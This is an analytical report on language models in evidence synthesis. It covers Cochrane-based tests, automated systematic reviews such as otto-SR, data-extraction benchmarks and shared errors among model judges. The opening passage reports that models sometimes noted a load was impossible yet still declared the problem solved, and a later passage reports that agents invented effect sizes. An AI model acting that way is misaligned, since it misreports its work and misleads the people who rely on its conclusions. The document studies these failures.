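Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 calculated the limits almost perfectly in separate questions, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they accepted beams loaded 30% beyond collapse. In some replies, they even stated that the load was too high but still reported the problem as solved.

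In a new set of designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones when it had to give a full answer. When asked only whether the load or speed was achievable, it rejected all 40 and none of the valid designs. With the Amazon reviews, by contrast, models criticized everything. The engineering question has a yes-or-no answer, while a question about "any statistical issues" encourages models to list some.

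Other remedies were less reliable. Giving Opus 5 a programming tool made no detectable difference, even though the code it wrote often printed a limit below the stated load. A scoring rule that heavily penalized wrong answers led Opus 4.8 to reject all 18 impossible disks, but it also led Claude Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 valid beams.

The perfect scores of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the gap has narrowed in the newest models, but they don't show how these models would treat a flawed source among several. An impossible beam problem has no correct answer, so the model only has to reject it, whereas a flawed report may still deserve some weight.

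### Checking each source before combining

These results favour asking narrow questions about each source before a model sees the sources together. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes a general design of this kind. A model reads each source separately and records its conclusion, a reliability level, the reasons and where the evidence came from. A fixed rule then combines the records and can return no answer.

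The rule has to count sources that don't support a conclusion as well as those that do. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and a model reading a source reports support for the claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the model reports support from two of three independent sources, the probability that the claim is true is about 39%. If it reports support from two of six, the probability is about 0.1%. A rule that counts only supporting sources treats the two cases alike.

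Reading sources separately also prevents the model from comparing passages across them. Wu recommends putting everything in one prompt when there are few sources and they don't conflict. The evidence for the design is thin, since the test of different reading methods had only 33 cases and Wu has not yet tested the proposed combining rule.

Separate checks also catch only the errors they are designed to detect. In Wu's working system, the reliability level depends on a source's length and whether the model gave grounded reasons for its reading, so a detailed report with an impossible interval could still get a high rating. *MetaRigor* (2026), a system for automated meta-analysis, assesses each randomized trial for five kinds of bias before rating the whole body of evidence, but none of the five concerns whether an interval is possible for the sample size. A few lines of ordinary code can check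 this for a simple percentage, if the model has correctly extracted the percentage, the interval and the number of participants.

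## Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Cochrane reviews suit a test of synthesis because each one lists the trials behind its conclusions. Researchers can give a model the same trials and compare its conclusion with the reviewers'. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) does this with 284 questions from 100 reviews. The team, mostly at Stanford University, released the test, called MedEvidence, in May 2025 with results for 24 models and later added a 25th. All of these models are now old, and there don't seem to be MedEvidence scores for the leading models of 2026.

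### Certainty of evidence

Cochrane is a non-profit organization with more than 30,000 volunteer authors. Its reviewers use the GRADE scale to rate evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have a high risk of bias, have conflicting results, leave a wide range of plausible effects, or studied different patients or outcomes from those in the question. They also lower it if they suspect that disappointing results went unpublished.

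One review can contain several certainty ratings. In a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, the reviewers found that two doses of Shanchol cut cases by 64% at two years and by 80% at five. They rated the certainty of the first finding moderate and that of the second high, although the first came from two trials with 168,540 participants and the second from a single trial with 54,519. The effect differed between the two trials, with 76% fewer cases in one and 45% fewer in the other.

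### From conclusions to questions

MedEvidence started with 6,709 Cochrane publications from 2014 to early 2024. It kept reviews with at most 12 included references, each with at least an abstract on PubMed, a public index of medical papers. That left 821 candidates, and three annotators wrote questions from 100 of them.

An annotator looked in the review's abstract for a statement comparing a treatment with an alternative, then rewrote it as a question about one outcome. There were five possible answers:

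- higher
- lower (for either of these, a cautious statement such as "may reduce" was enough)
- no difference
- uncertain effect, if the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't draw a definite conclusion
- insufficient data, if no study had enough data on this treatment, comparison and outcome

The annotator then collected the studies behind the statement. A question stayed in the test only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the meta-analysis. Models received a study's full text if it was openly available and otherwise only its abstract.

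One question is whether stroke prevention is higher, lower or the same with transcatheter device closure, in which doctors plug a small hole in the heart, compared with medical therapy. The sources are three trials, and the review's answer is "no difference". Sixteen of 24 models got this right. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one trial found a benefit in some of its analyses. In that trial, comparing all patients by the treatment they were assigned gave a p-value of 0.08, and comparing them by the treatment they received gave 0.007. Reviewers normally rely on the first comparison, since patients who drop or switch treatments may differ from the rest.

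### Scores and input length

DeepSeek V3 had the highest score, 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Both figures have a margin of error of about six points, so either model could be better. Random guessing would score 20%, and DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4% when it answered without the studies.

Three clinicians from outside the project answered 20 questions with the same material, spending about ten minutes on each. They got between 13 and 15 right (65% to 75%), for an average of 71.7%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that no model matches the best expert, but 20 questions are too few to establish this, since a model with DeepSeek V3's average would get 12 or 13 right.

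Scoring was also strict about format. DeepSeek V3 was marked wrong on one question because it put the correct answer in bold type. Format errors severely lowered the scores of several weak models, but even among correctly formatted answers, only 58% were right on average.

Accuracy fell as the studies got longer, though not for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Questions with full texts were harder than those with abstracts:

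| Model | Abstracts only | Full texts only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 52% | 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60% | 52% | 63% |
| Average of all models | 50% | 30% | 39% |

The columns cover different questions, so length may not be the cause. A fairer comparison uses the same questions with either full texts or abstracts alone. The best models usually did better with full texts, by 4.8 points for DeepSeek R1. Many weak models did better with abstracts alone, by as much as 24.8 points for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, which has extra medical training. Length therefore seems to have hurt mainly the weaker models.

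The number of studies had no clear effect either. Even on questions with a single study, no model reached 60% accuracy, so combining studies can't be the only difficulty. All 24 models got one of these questions wrong. Its study tested the drug methylphenidate against a placebo for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug works better than a placebo. The reviewers correctly compared the two groups directly and found no difference. If fatigue falls by six points in one group and four in the other, the first change may be significant and the second not, even though the two-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

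The models also all failed a question about whether exercise changes the number of people who fall. The only study reported the number of falls, which is different because one person can fall several times. The correct answer was "insufficient data", but GPT-4.1 answered "no difference". The official comparing reports on bed alarms would need a model that can distinguish these outcomes.

### Conclusions that no single trial shows

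Accuracy depended heavily on whether the individual studies led to the same answer as the review. DeepSeek V3 was tested on each question with one study at a time and with all the studies together. With all the studies, it got 92% of the questions right when every study alone had led it to the review's answer, and 41% when none had.

A review can rightly reach a conclusion that none of its trials shows, because pooling reduces random error. Suppose three trials of bed alarms find 5, 6 and 7 fewer falls per 100 patients, each with a standard error of 4. The 95% confidence intervals extend 7.8 falls to either side. All three include zero, so each trial reports no significant difference. Each trial gets the usual meta-analysis weight, here 1/4², or 1/16. The pooled estimate is 6 fewer falls, and its standard error is:

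1 ÷ √(sum of the weights) = 1 ÷ √(3/16) = 2.3

The pooled interval of 1.5 to 10.5 fewer falls excludes zero, so the trials together show a reduction. A model that only tallies each trial's conclusion would count three results of "no significant difference" and miss the reduction.

This happened with a review of resuscitation by untrained bystanders. None of three trials found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. The pooled result showed 21% higher survival with continuous compressions, with an interval from 1% to 46%. A model that compared the separate results gave the answer "no difference".

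Reviewers can also reach a different conclusion from a trial's own if they discount its results. Suppose the only trial of an alarm has 60 patients in each group, and the nurses record that 12 patients fell without an alarm and 4 with one. The difference is 13 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 25, so the benefit is statistically significant. But the nurses knew who had an alarm, and they had to decide whether sliding off a chair counted as a fall. If they missed four patients who fell in the alarm group, the real difference is 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 20, so a careful reviewer could answer "uncertain effect".

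In a review about the timing of HIV treatment, one of the two trials found that early treatment significantly raised the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction, and a model answered "higher". But the reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the doctors making the subjective diagnosis knew which treatment each patient had received.

However, the gap between 92% and 41% exaggerates the difficulty of combining studies. If a question has only one study, answering it from each study separately is almost the same task as the test, so results on the two are bound to be partly related. DeepSeek V3 also made mistakes when judging single studies. Two clinicians who checked its judgements agreed with 74% of them.

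Still, the sample answers suggest that models compared whether each trial was significant instead of pooling the results. Two trials of the drug donepezil in multiple sclerosis had p-values of 0.036 and 0.097 for doctors' impressions of patients' thinking. DeepSeek R1 called this conflicting evidence, though both trials estimated effects in the same direction and the reviewers' pooled result was significant. A model that can run code could do this calculation, but the test didn't include that.

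### "Uncertain" and "no difference"

Models did worst on questions where the review's answer was "uncertain effect". They seldom chose it and often answered "no difference" instead. The distinction matters for decisions, because an interval from one fewer fall to one more per 100 patients shows that alarms make little difference, while an interval from 15 fewer to 15 more leaves room for a large benefit or serious harm.

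One question compared daily COVID-19 tests for pupils and staff with ten days of isolation after contact with a case. The only trial found almost equal rates of infection with symptoms, with an interval from 25% lower to 22% higher. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but the reviewers were uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The question also covered infections without symptoms. No model answered correctly, even with the full text available.

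DeepSeek V3 gave a more careful answer in another example. A trial with 87 premature babies recorded two cases of a bowel disease in one group and none in the other. DeepSeek V3 was the only one of 24 models to answer "uncertain effect", and the reason it gave was that such small numbers couldn't support a conclusion.

Telling models to be careful didn't reliably help. A longer prompt that had them summarize each study's design and patients and grade its evidence before answering improved the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's score by nearly 20 points. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. Worked examples were more useful for some models. Providing three examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 45% to 63%, although DeepSeek V3's fell from 62% to 58%.

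### How far reviews can serve as an answer key

A Cochrane conclusion is itself a judgement, which matters most for the distinction between "no difference" and "uncertain", the hardest one for models. Reviewers might write "no significant difference" about a result that others would call uncertain, and the annotators recorded that phrase as "no difference". In one question about giving fluids during surgery, four trials found no significant difference in major complications between two methods, although the rates in one trial were 5% and 15%. GPT-4.1 answered "no difference", while the reviewers considered the evidence too poor to tell. If the reviewers had written only that they found no significant difference, GPT-4.1's answer would have been marked correct. The clinicians also agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and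 1 means complete agreement.

Some models lacked information that the reviewers had. Only 114 of the 329 studies came with their full text. The annotators checked that the studies gave the usable numbers needed for pooling, but didn't check for the details needed to judge bias. For example, an abstract may not mention that the nurses who recorded falls knew which patients had alarms. The missing information makes some failures on "uncertain effect" excusable, though not the one about COVID-19 tests.

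MedEvidence also draws on few trials per question. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, count an average of 2.18, and 86% of the questions have three or fewer. The limit of 12 references per review kept the annotators' work manageable, but it means that MedEvidence can't measure how well a model combines 40 reports.

### Implausible trials and open searches

Mo and colleagues used 203 of the questions to test scepticism more directly. They replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the studies, with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. For example, a model might read trials in which doctors treated patients with heroin or a bowling ball. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the answer that fitted the altered evidence. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the treatments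 increased each model's "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

That doesn't prove that the models treated the trials as credible. The question requires a comparison based on the studies supplied, so "lower" can be a correct reading of absurd evidence. But the models could have added a warning to that answer, and they rarely did. When they were given no studies, they were more likely to answer "uncertain".

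Models also have difficulty judging ordinary flaws in trials. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests ten models on Cochrane's procedure for assessing bias in a trial. When a model's judgement was wrong, the passages it relied on still overlapped with the relevant ones by 0.42 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so finding the right passage was often not enough. Models were also right in 51% to 72% of cases where they had found little of the evidence, which suggests that they often guess from general knowledge.

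The closest evidence on current models comes from a harder task, in which the model must also find the studies. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, took 268 questions from Cochrane reviews published after January 2025. Research agents searched the web and wrote a conclusion, while a filter blocked Cochrane's reviews and anything newer than the review in question. A program then split the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts and calculated:

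precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best agent in the main test, o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337, and GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411. A conclusion gets about 0.41 if the review supports half of its facts and contradicts none, and the conclusion covers 35% of the reviewers' facts. GPT-6.1 Sol's score therefore doesn't mean it was right 41% of the time. Even true statements lower the score if they don't appear in the review's abstract or plain-language summary. Two doctors also agreed on only 69% of the labels for precision. But the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring method alone can't explain such low results.

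Searching did little to improve scores. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory and 0.300 with filtered search. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of agents' work and found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating the certainty of very uncertain evidence or inventing an effect size. Six records had errors in finding or choosing sources. OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for clinicians, ran without the filter and could therefore find the review, but about half of its conclusions still contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

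### Whether the answer follows the balance of the sources

*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) reports an older, simpler test of whether a summary changes when the balance of its sources changes. For example, a summary of film reviews should become less favourable if more critics dislike the film. The test covered opinions and medical evidence, using models up to GPT-4. Even the best models responded too little to changes in the mix of positive and negative sources, and too much to changes in the order of the sources. Results improved when a program generated several deliberately different summaries and kept the one whose verdict best matched the expected average, or none if all were poor.

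Order mattered less in MedEvidence. The five models tested with shuffled studies scored 1 to 5 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Questions had two studies on average, so there were few ways to reorder them.

A much larger project had more stable results. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to review research on high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures for reasons physicists still disagree about. The model read about 18,000 highly cited papers and scored each one's support for nine explanations from 0 to 5. It scored each paper separately, and ordinary calculations combined the scores, so it never had to assess thousands of papers at once.

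The team repeated the scoring for 50 random papers with reworded prompts, paraphrased abstracts, different temperature settings and other OpenAI models. The overall pattern of scores hardly changed, though switching models caused the most disagreement. Part of this stability may come from most scores being zero. Only 5,446 of the papers supported any explanation, and those papers supported 1.8 explanations on average, so about 27 of the 450 scores in a typical sample of 50 would be above zero. Models from one company may also share the same errors, and there is no answer key to reveal them.

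The combined result also depends on the weights people choose. When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to often-cited papers and newer research techniques, support for some explanations shifted, even though the model's scores stayed the same. For copper-based superconductors, an explanation involving waves of electric charge gained support. Unlike the weights in a meta-analysis, citations partly reflect how popular a paper is. The project therefore measures what physicists have argued in print, and the team leaves the question of which explanation is right to theory and experiment.

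## An automated systematic review compared with human reviewers

The strongest evidence for relying on models comes from otto-SR, a system that automates several stages of a systematic review. It starts with thousands of search results and has to find the right trials among them, whereas the models in MedEvidence were given the right trials and only had to reach the reviewers' conclusion. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues released their first results in June 2025 and later revised the paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

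### How otto-SR works

A user uploads the records from a database search. GPT-4.1 checks each title and abstract against the review's inclusion criteria, then does the same with the full texts of the remaining articles. Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs into structured text, and o3-mini-high extracts the required data from each included study. The extracted numbers then go into a meta-analysis. According to otto-SR's own project page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the process can run with or without people checking the steps.

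This design avoids some of the difficulties of long inputs. The system screens articles and extracts their data one at a time, then combines the results with a statistical calculation, so no model has to synthesize dozens of trials in prose. The models date from early 2025, and current ones might do better, but the system can't recover a study that the database search missed.

### Tests of screening, extraction and bias assessment

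Cao and colleagues tested screening on 32,357 records from five reviews. They tested extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. In both tests, graduate-level researchers did the same work in the traditional way, with two people per task:

| Measure | Otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant articles rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
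| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Out of 100 relevant articles, otto-SR would miss about three and the researchers about 18. The system also rejected irrelevant articles almost as reliably as the researchers did, so it didn't catch more relevant ones simply by keeping everything.

The screening result depends on who the human reviewers were. The original review teams, who were also human, supplied the correct answers, so 81.7% can't be a general limit on what people achieve. Someone new to a topic may also read the criteria differently from the team that wrote them. Elicit, a company that sells a competing tool, cites a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 69% for pairs of human reviewers screening abstracts. Such a pair would miss only two of every 100 relevant articles but would pass on 31 of every 100 irrelevant ones. Reviewers can be that cautious with abstracts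 because they will read the full texts later, whereas Cao and colleagues compared decisions with those made after full-text screening. Compared with more cautious reviewers, otto-SR might be faster and pass on fewer irrelevant articles, but be no more sensitive.

For extraction, Cao and colleagues had adjudicators who didn't know where each answer came from settle the reference values, instead of assuming the original reviews were correct. However, *meta-pipe* (2026), which presents another automated review system, points out that a language model judged otto-SR's answers. A model may accept a wrong value that a specialist would reject, though it could make this mistake with the researchers' answers too.

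A third test compared otto-SR's assessments of bias in 345 studies with an adjudicated standard. Agreement was 0.98 for randomized trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores are much better than other researchers' results with Cochrane's procedure for assessing bias, but the measures differ and this test had no human comparison group.

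### Twelve Cochrane reviews updated

In the fourth test, Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database, starting from 146,276 records. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review.

The extra studies were unevenly distributed. An early project page, Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), counts 54 of them, and the first version of the paper gives a median of two per review. The six reviews with the fewest therefore had at most 12 between them, and the other six had at least 42. The project page also reports that otto-SR found all 64 original studies, but 64 and 54 make a total of 118, not 114. The totals would match if the system had missed four of the original studies.

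Three conclusions changed. In two reviews, a result became statistically significant, and in one review, a result lost its significance. A result can become significant even if the estimated effect stays the same, because pooling more trials narrows the confidence interval.

Two people reviewed every discrepancy before the new meta-analyses used otto-SR's output. The three changed conclusions therefore show what the system can do together with human reviewers, but not how many conclusions would have been wrong without the reviewers. Checking discrepancies also can't reveal a mistake that otto-SR and the original authors both made, since their results would agree.

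According to the first version of the paper, Otto-SR took two days to complete all 12 reviews, which would take people an estimated 12 work-years or so. That comparison favors Otto-SR too much, because it updated the main analysis of each review, while a full Cochrane review also covers other outcomes, rates the certainty of the evidence and explains the results. The first abstract concluded that models can "autonomously" conduct reviews with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract omits both terms and the two-day figure, but Cao kept "superhuman" and the two days in an abstract for a conference in May 2026.

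The number of irrelevant articles also affects how much time people save, because someone still has to sort out the ones that pass screening. If the specificity from the first test held for the Cochrane reviews, about 3,000 irrelevant records would have passed screening alongside the 114 eligible studies. Human reviewers with a specificity of 98.1% would have let through about 2,800.

### Multiplying the stages

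A relevant study contributes a correct figure to a review only if the reviewers include the study and copy the figure correctly. As an illustration, the chance of both is the product of the two rates:

otto-SR: 0.967 × 0.931 = 0.90

human reviewers: 0.817 × 0.797 = 0.65

With 40 relevant reports on bed alarms, the official could expect otto-SR to get the correct number of falls from 36 of them, and human reviewers from 26. The gap between them is 15 percentage points in screening and 13 in extraction, but 25 points across the two steps combined.

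These products are only rough estimates, because the two rates come from different sets of reviews and multiplying them assumes that errors at the two stages are unrelated. A confusingly written report is probably harder both to screen and to extract data from. If the system tends to miss the reports it would also have misread, the remaining ones are easier and the true product is higher than 0.90.

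A meta-analysis also needs several figures from each study, and Cao and colleagues tested about nine data points per study. If errors were independent, otto-SR would get all nine right for 53% of the studies it included, and human reviewers for 13%. Including the chance of wrongly excluding a study at screening lowers these figures to 51% and 11%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult studies, so more studies than this should be free of errors, but the chance of getting a whole study right clearly has to be calculated separately from the chance of getting a single figure right.

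The calculation also ignores mistakes in the search, irrelevant studies that get through, and later checks that catch errors. Testing a complete system avoids some of these problems. *MetaRigor* reports such a test, with seven published reviews and 2,133 reference facts covering the extracted data, the bias assessments and the finished manuscript:

| System | Reported facts that were correct | Reference facts correctly reported |
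|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 83% | 72% |
| Codex | 74% | 61% |
| meta-pipe | 66% | 38% |
| OpenHands | 60% | 45% |

For every system, the share of reference facts it reported correctly was lower than the share of its statements that were correct, so omissions were a bigger problem than errors. But some errors were serious. For one stroke trial, meta-pipe reported 58 patients with the worst outcomes in the treatment group, when the correct number was 36. The developers of MetaRigor ran this comparison themselves, and it did not include otto-SR.

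### Errors in published reviews

People also make many extraction errors in published reviews. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 201 systematic reviews of adverse events that found at least one extraction error in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews.

Those percentages are high partly because a single mistake is enough to count. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* found errors in 1,762 of 10,386 entries, or 17%. At that rate, a meta-analysis with six entries would have a 67% chance of containing an error if the errors were independent. The 17% rate is also close to the researchers' 20% error rate in the otto-SR test, which makes that part of the human comparison credible.

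After the researchers corrected these errors in the data, fewer than 10% of the meta-analyses differed meaningfully from the original results. *Evaluation of the replicability* also describes a smaller project that repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews. Half could not be fully replicated, but none of the new results differed meaningfully from the originals.

Older studies mostly agree. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes how a statistician checked 42 reviews from one Cochrane group and found errors in half of them. All the errors changed the pooled results, but none changed a review's conclusions. In another study, Gøtzsche and colleagues checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error, and in 70% of those the pooled estimate was also wrong.

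Some apparent errors have no clear correction. *Accelerating evidence synthesis for safety assessment through ClinicalTrials.gov platform* identifies 1,497 trials whose data human reviewers had extracted wrongly. For 457 of them (30.5%), the researchers couldn't supply the right value because the review had not clearly defined the safety outcome. In a review of bed alarms, for example, two careful people might report different numbers of falls if nobody had decided whether sliding off a chair counts. The paper also reports that some reviewers counted two reports of one trial as two trials, as GPT-5.5 did with medical papers.

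### Why other extraction tests give lower scores

In a test published in May 2026, newer models than those in otto-SR scored far lower. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, had four models extract 22 facts from each of 91 papers about using AI to analyse brain scans. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the most right (56.4%) and GPT-5.2 the fewest (46.5%), with Claude Opus 4.5 at 51.3% and Perplexity's Sonar Pro at 52.1%. The results depended heavily on the type of fact:

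| Difficulty | Examples | Correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Year, study design | 89–93% |
| Medium | Type of scan, country of the data | 47–63% |
| Complex | Sample size, definition of the correct diagnosis | 3–16% |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' wording exactly, after a program had standardized common abbreviations and number formats. All four models scored 0% on the main measure of performance reported in each paper, although they had found the right measure in about 90% of the papers. They scored only 29% to 34% on the name of the journal, although they agreed closely with one another. Those scores were probably low because the experts wrote the names in a different form.

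Sanlier and colleagues rescored the same answers by meaning. Three people accepted a different abbreviation or synonym if it didn't change the content. Every model then scored between 80.5% and 83.4%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from ten points to less than three, so most of the original gap reflected how the models phrased their answers.

Even after rescoring, the models were about ten points below otto-SR's 93.1%. The task may explain much of this gap. Several of the 22 questions required judgement about matters such as whether a paper had clearly described how it divided its data or had risked testing an AI system on its training data. Rescoring helped least with complex questions like these. The models also had to answer all 22 questions in one reply, with their extended reasoning modes off, and they received plain text without the original figures and table layouts.

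The same field can be easy to extract from some papers and hard to extract from others. For sample size, exact-match accuracy in the neuroimaging papers ranged from 4.4% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Gemini. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, human checkers judged 96.7% of the sample sizes correct, and 92.8% of 1,075 fields overall. A meta-analysis usually states its total number of participants prominently, while a paper on brain scans may give separate numbers of patients, scans and images, each divided into training and test sets. People who check a completed form may also accept an answer that an exact match would reject.

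Scoring rules can favour one type of data within a single study. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis studies. The models extracted 82% to 92% of the background items without error, but only 28% to 81% of the outcome data. A background item counted as error-free if about 80% of its content was right, while an outcome needed every number to be right. Most of the outcome errors were missing values, and invented values made up at most 10% on average for any model. When the team repeated the extraction weeks later, only 45% to 66% of the outcome results agreed across sessions.

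In a randomized trial by Ishikane and colleagues, reviewers worked with and without summaries from OpenAI's o3, and the reported extraction accuracy was 100%, but this score may mean very little. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, reconstructed the program and found that o3 received only the first 10,000 characters of each article. The program's seven fields covered things like theme, place and time, which an abstract usually contains, and none was specifically for an effect size or a number of events.

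Only two of the four articles that Challener and O'Horo could identify reported original research. The limit cut off more than half of the results section in one and everything after the heading of the first table in the other. The scoring was also lenient. One reviewer gave the wrong month for the start of a vaccine study and mistook its 309 patients with mpox for vaccinated people, but the summary still counted as accurate. The trial shows that a prepared summary can fit into reviewers' work. It provides no evidence about extracting the figures that a meta-analysis needs, and the limit also prevented any test of whether o3 could find them.

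Capable models can therefore score 0%, 51%, 93% or 100%. The useful figure for the official would be the accuracy for numbers of falls, injuries and patients in each group, because these numbers go into the meta-analysis. An average that includes publication years and country names could be high even if many of those numbers were wrong.

### When several models screen the same abstracts

Cochrane requires at least two people to select studies and extract data, which raises the question of whether a second model could replace the second person. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) proposes accepting a decision only if three models all agree on it and sending everything else to a human reviewer.

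They tried this on six datasets, using models from 2024 or earlier. They report accuracy for a majority vote on all the abstracts and for the abstracts on which all three models agreed. The difference between the two gives the approximate accuracy of the majority when the models split:

| Abstracts in dataset | Share on which all three agreed | Accuracy when all agreed | Approximate accuracy when they split |
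|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 57% | 81% | 60% |
| 173 | 61% | 96% | 65% |
| 200 | 79% | 96% | 77% |
| 471 | 85% | 99% | 72% |
| 1,998 | 82% | 94% | 72% |
| 2,499 | 82% | 98% | 65% |

Disagreement between the models was a useful sign of error in every dataset. Having people review the abstracts on which the models disagreed should remove many errors and still leave about four in five abstracts to the models. But Hilkenmeier and colleagues exaggerate the advantage over a majority vote, because they compare accuracy on the agreed abstracts, which are easier, with accuracy on all abstracts.

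All three models can also agree to reject a relevant study. In the dataset of 173 abstracts, they rejected 15% of the relevant abstracts on which they agreed. No human would check these rejections, because the reviewer sees only the abstracts on which the models disagree.

To catch poor performance early, Hilkenmeier and colleagues recommend that people screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts first and stop if the models do badly on them. The sample may contain too few relevant articles for this check to work well. If the official's archive held 4,000 documents, a 15% random sample would contain about six of the 40 relevant reports. A system that loses a fifth of relevant reports would have a 26% chance of keeping all six. Adding reports the official already knows are relevant to the sample would make the check more sensitive.

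### When several models extract the same data

Sanlier and colleagues measured agreement in extraction, using the four models' answers about the neuroimaging papers. They took the most common answer when there was one:

| Answers from the four models | Items | Correct by exact match | Correct by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 910 | 86% | 95% |
| Three the same | 330 | 53% | 73% |
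| Two the same, two others different | 321 | 30% | 72% |

The models split two against two on another 88 items and gave four different answers on 345. At least one answer was right in meaning for 96% of those 345. Many apparent disagreements were therefore only different phrasings of a correct answer, so a program that compares wording would create a lot of unnecessary work for people.

When all the models agreed, their answers were reliable only for simple facts. By exact match, these answers were correct 97% of the time for simple items, 73% for medium ones and 38% for complex ones, although the models agreed on only 21 of the complex items.

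Sanlier and colleagues estimate that accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agree and fully reviewing the rest would cut human effort by 59%. They assume that a quick check takes a fifth as much work as a full review, but they didn't measure this. The procedure also leaves a 5% error rate in the accepted answers, even when they are scored by meaning. The official might tolerate that in an average over many reports, but if a report describes an injury caused by an alarm, it would be safer to have a person read the original.

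### Shared errors

Those remaining errors suggest that the models tend to err on the same items. When answers were judged by meaning, each model was wrong about 18% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about two of the 1,994 items, and they would rarely have given the same wrong answer. But they gave the same wrong answer on 43. Some of these may be mistakes in the experts' reference data, and some papers are harder for everyone, but a reviewer who relied on agreement between the models would have accepted all 43 answers.

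Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured shared errors more directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026). They had models judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula for dependent sources, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

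Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated across companies as within one, so using different companies' models didn't solve the problem.

These figures give a rough idea of what a second strong model could catch. Suppose two models each make 8 errors in 100 decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. The chance that both are wrong on the same decision is:

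0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048

The second model would repeat about 5 of the first model's 8 errors and expose about 3. If the two models' errors were independent, it would expose more than 7.

A weaker model may expose more errors but also cause more false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between strong and small open models, but the small ones were right about 66% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, a small model would expose between 4 and 5 of the strong model's 8 errors. It would also disagree with about 30 of the strong model's 92 correct decisions, and a person would have to settle each disagreement.

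The correlations may not carry over exactly from judging which response is better to copying numbers out of a trial. Human reviewers can also share errors, for example when a badly labelled table misleads both. Still, agreement between two models provides much less assurance than their separate error rates suggest. A second model works well for deciding what people should read first, but a human second reviewer remains valuable for checking figures that could change a conclusion.

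### Outside tests of otto-SR

No independent replication of otto-SR seems to have appeared. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that the developers had not publicly released the tool as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily test it. *meta-pipe* adds that Cao and colleagues give no cost data, but acknowledges that there is evidence otto-SR works and none yet for meta-pipe.

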